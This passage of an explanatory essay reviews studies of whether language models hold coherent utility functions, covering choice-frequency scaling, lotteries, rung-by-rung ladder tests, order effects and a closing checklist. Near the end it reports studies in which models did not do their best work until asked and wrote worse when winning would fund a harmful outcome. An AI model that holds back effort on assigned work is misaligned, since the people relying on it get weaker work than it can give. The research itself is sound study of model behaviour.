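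Economists call both of these random-utility models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the usual way language models generate text has exactly this form. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It then picks a token with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. The scores serve as utilities, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. If a model's internal computations are open to inspection, a researcher can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

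### A scale that comes from noise

Suppose the frequencies of 90% and 75%, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, came from a temperature of 1. A temperature of ½ would square the odds, to 81 to 1 and 9 to 1, and double both utility gaps. The ratio of the gaps wouldn't change. The gap between A and B is exactly twice the gap between B and C at either temperature, because 9 is 3 squared.

Gérard Debreu gave general conditions in 1958 under which such ratios have meaning. The main one is that, for any four outcomes a, b, c and d, if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d. If there are also enough outcomes to produce every intermediate probability, there is a utility function whose differences are in the same order as the choice probabilities, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation. So choice frequencies can provide a cardinal utility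 function without lotteries or an assumed formula for the noise.

But this function need not be the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. On the fitted scale, B is one third of the way from C to A. If the scale also gave the model's expected utilities, the model would be indifferent between B and a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C. The frequencies don't imply this, because they measure how reliably the model tells two outcomes apart, while indifference to the lottery depends on which risks it would accept. The linear robot and the deadline robot could choose between guaranteed delays with the same frequencies and still disagree about the coin toss. Testing whether the fitted scale gives expected utilities therefore requires offering the model lotteries.

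### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this method to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because these outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs that seemed most informative. They then fitted Thurstone's formula to the answers.

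Several tests measured the coherence of the models' preferences. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Among random sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. An agent that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions are cyclic.

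Their evidence for completeness is weaker. They measured how confidently each model chose and treated greater confidence as a sign of completeness, though they accept that confident choices may still be incoherent. A forced choice also can't reveal a gap in preferences. Buchanan and Foster's completeness measure has a similar limitation, because it is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed options and so tests whether the model follows the format.

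To test whether models' preferences fit expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of options and fitted a utility to each. They then compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two were closer for models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to a weighted average of its utilities for particular candidates winning.

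This is the right kind of test for whether the scale serves as expected utility, but a small average error can hide systematic failures. For example, a model could make the Allais choices and still have a small error on most lotteries.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that the utilities affect decisions. In one test, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In another test, they trained simple classifiers to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate for larger models, which suggests that the models encode something like the utilities internally.

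The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. For N units of a good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve u(N) = a ln N + b, with different constants for each good, and found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. These rates depend only on which quantities have equal utility, so renumbering the utilities in the same order wouldn't change them. But the rates rest on the assumption that an even split between two outcomes means the model values them equally, and a position bias can also produce an even split.

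### Choices between risky options in 2026

Two later studies focused on risk. One of them, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), tested whether several models satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once.

They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail by offering it a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble. The model switched from one to the other almost exactly where the expected amounts were equal. For example, it would take a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. This is consistent with a utility function that is linear in money, but also with a model that has learned to treat such questions as arithmetic.

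A prompt could easily change these choices. The model almost never gambled when the prompt told it to show fear, and when told to show anger, it took gambles with a lower expected value than the sure amount. Tak and colleagues found that inducing emotions reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly. The model's choices therefore remained fairly coherent while its attitude to risk changed, so a utility function fitted under one prompt may not describe the same model under another.

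Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, and every model was averse to risk. They assumed a utility function with a single parameter for risk aversion. A simple example is the expected return minus k times the variance. With returns and standard deviations in percentages, an investment with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 has the same utility as one with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 20 if 5 − 100k = 12 − 400k, which gives a k of about 0.023. A model that picks the safer investment has a higher k.

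Buchanan and Foster's result seems to conflict with the near-neutrality that Tak and colleagues found, but Buchanan and Foster required the model to answer with a single token and no reasoning, and their options listed standard deviations instead of prizes. Either difference could have affected the model's choices, and a modeller who wanted to predict both kinds of choice might need two utility functions.

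The twelve models ranked investments consistently and nearly always avoided an investment that was worse on both measures. They did much worse on two other tests. How strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved to a different place in the menu or when a clearly worse third option was added. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a third option never affects the odds between the other two. Buchanan and Foster note that these shifts changed the strength of a preference more than its direction, so they affected the choice mainly when two options were close. The shifts would also distort the gaps between fitted utilities more than their order.

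Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. A designer can therefore train a system to choose according to a given utility function, at least for one type of menu.

### One hundred ladders

If a model has utilities, they should also predict its choices when an outcome gets slightly better or worse. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026). They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders.

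They compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, asking each question ten times in each order. A model with coherent preferences should pick a higher rung at least as often as a lower one against the same statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which passes if it never falls. If it falls, there is a cycle, such as preferring rung 5 to rung 4 when asked directly, rung 4 to some other statement, and that statement to rung 5.

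Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed. One of these was a base model, which had no training as an assistant, and only 10.1% of its curves passed. Without it, the average is 62.8%. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose directly between two rungs of the same ladder, the models other than the base model picked the higher one about 97% of the time on average.

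The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for the six models that they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six. Size didn't have the effect that Mazeika and colleagues reported, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make them more coherent, but they didn't test this.

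### How much of the gap is real

The difference between 97% and 59.5% exaggerates the problem, because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. A curve has six steps from one rung to the next, so about 60% of curves would pass if each step were independently correct 92% of the time. If we also require every direct comparison within a ladder to be correct, only 817 of the 1,500 combinations of model and ladder pass, or 54%. The 97% is also partly due to selection, since Ajayi and colleagues kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 had put in the intended order.

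Random variation could explain some failures too. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a coherent curve. If these were a model's true probabilities and each rung's result came from 20 independent trials, the observed curve would drop from one rung to the next at least once more than half the time, so a perfectly coherent model could score below 50%.

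But the trials were probably far from independent. The experimenters set the temperature to 0, so a model should give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. A steady bias toward the first option can't explain the failures either, because a better rung would still win at least as often as a worse one in each order. The most likely cause is that a rung's wording makes it more or less attractive than its place on the ladder implies, and repeating the question wouldn't remove this effect. Chance may matter more for models that reason before answering, because their reasoning can vary between trials.

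Ajayi and colleagues describe a check for sampling noise but report no results from it. The check resamples each curve 2,000 times and treats the failures as genuine if fewer than half of the resampled curves are in order. By that standard, even their example of a coherent curve would count as incoherent.

Some ladders may also be flawed. One of the checks used GPT-5.5 to look for steps that changed something other than the intended property. All six steps were clearly sound in only 9 of the 146 ladders tested, and the results for most of the 100 that remained were inconclusive.

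A model can also pass while ignoring the rungs. If it always prefers the other statement, the win rate is 0 on every rung and the curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat. Only 58% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest proportion of any configuration.

These points suggest that the incoherence is smaller than the headline figure implies, but they don't remove it. A model that gets 92% of steps right still reverses about one in twelve. Ajayi and colleagues also found that knowing which rung a statement was on clearly helped to predict held-out choices, so the models did respond to the improvements. These results are consistent with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart, whereas neighbouring rungs are close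 together, and noise or wording is more likely to reverse a close comparison.

### What averaging can hide

All of these ladder results, like Mazeika and colleagues' utilities, are averages over the two orders in which the options were presented. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed that averaging can create an ordering that wasn't there. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each describing the violation of a moral principle such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They compared seven principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

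One study read the probability of each answer from the model's first token and compared the results with three standards of transitivity. The least strict requires a single ranking of the options such that, for every pair, the model favours the higher-ranked option at least half the time. The second raises this threshold to 90%. The third allows the model to draw at random from several rankings.

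The earlier example with A, B and C shows how these standards differ. If A beats B in 90% of trials and B beats C in 75%, the ranking A, B, C meets the least strict standard as long as A beats C at least half the time. If the model draws each answer from one of several rankings, A has to beat C at least 65% of the time, because at most 10% of the draws can put B above A and at most 25% can put C above B. The ranking fails the 90% standard however often A beats C, because B beats C only 75% of the time.

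Of the 60 sets, 36 met the least strict standard, 13 were consistent with a mixture of rankings and 8 met the 90% standard. These are poor results for an agent with a stable ranking, but far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and random answers would produce a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. Results varied between models, with GPT-5.2 meeting the least strict standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% standard in 6.

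The order of the stories was the larger problem. Wasson and colleagues compared each set with a set that had the same stories in reverse order, and the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the principle against causing physical harm went from most serious to second least serious.

When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the least strict standard and the mixture standard. The four averaged rankings were almost identical. A small example explains how this can happen. The numbers are the probabilities that the first option in each pair wins:

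| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B against C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A against C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In set 1 the model favours A over B, B over C and C over A. In set 2 it favours A over C, C over B and B over A. Both sets contain a cycle, but their average ranks A above B and B above C.

Wasson and colleagues averaged over different stories as well as different orders, which hides more than averaging over two orders of the same question, and they tested the models without reasoning. Still, their result is a good reason to distrust an average reported without the separate results behind it. A model that prefers x when x comes first and y when y comes first averages 50%, which doesn't match its preference in either order.

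### Offering models what they prefer

Even a stable ranking may have no effect on what a model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and area.

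Many of those choices were easy, since an outcome that saves 1,000 people will usually be preferred to one that saves a single person. Within the same religion, country or species, utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved. This pattern is much more regular than the ladders, probably because numbers are easier to compare than descriptions and because a fitted utility smooths over many answers. Accuracy was lowest for policies, which have no quantities to compare, at 92.1%.

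Next, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to pay for a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which work was better without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

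| What the prompt adds | Compared with | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A direct request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes had at most a small effect. The judges declared a tie in more than half of these comparisons. A larger gap between the two utilities didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

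An agent with a utility function would not necessarily do better work for an outcome it prefers. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning by δ. The effort is worthwhile if

δ × [u(outcome) − u(no outcome)]

is greater than its cost. If effort costs nothing, the agent will do its best for any outcome that is better than none, whether it ranks the outcome high or low. The fitted utilities can't tell us which outcomes those are, because their zero is arbitrary. Even the lowest-ranked outcomes in the religion category involved saving someone's life.

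However, directly asking the models for effort improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. If extra effort has some downside for them, they should still have made more of it for an outcome they value. Yet even the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

The models may also not have believed the promise. An agent can say which of two states of the world is better without believing that either will happen, but an incentive works only if the agent thinks its effort will make a difference. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which is some evidence that they took the stated consequences into account. But Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the harmful text without expecting anything to follow from it.

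Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by questionnaires should not count as evidence of motivation. This seems right for the models and tasks they studied, though they didn't test the latest frontier models. They describe an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Choosing a charity or naming a painting to save from a fire is similar to answering a question about preferences, so fitted utilities may predict such choices much better than they predict effort.

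### A checklist for claims about utility functions

The claim that an AI system has a utility function can mean several things, and each of these tests supports a different part of it.

1. *Order effects.* Look for the results in each order before averaging. If the ranking changes when the options swap places, a single utility function fitted to the average describes neither set of choices.

2. *Held-out pairs.* Compare the accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always saving more lives, and check the close pairs separately. Success supports an ordinal utility function for the outcomes on the list, under the prompt used.

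3. *New variations.* Improve or worsen an outcome slightly and see whether the choices move in the same direction. Repeat the questions so that you can separate noise from stable reversals, and don't give credit for curves that stay flat because the model ignores the change. Success suggests that the utilities extend beyond the original list.

4. *Lotteries.* Measure utilities with one set of lotteries and use them to predict choices in another, including pairs like Allais's. Without this step, the gaps between the numbers may reflect only how consistently the model answers.

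5. *Behaviour outside the questionnaire.* Give the system a task in which its actions affect an outcome it ranks high or low. Check that it could do better, that it has reason to believe the outcome depends on its work, and that nothing in the prompt tells it how hard to try.
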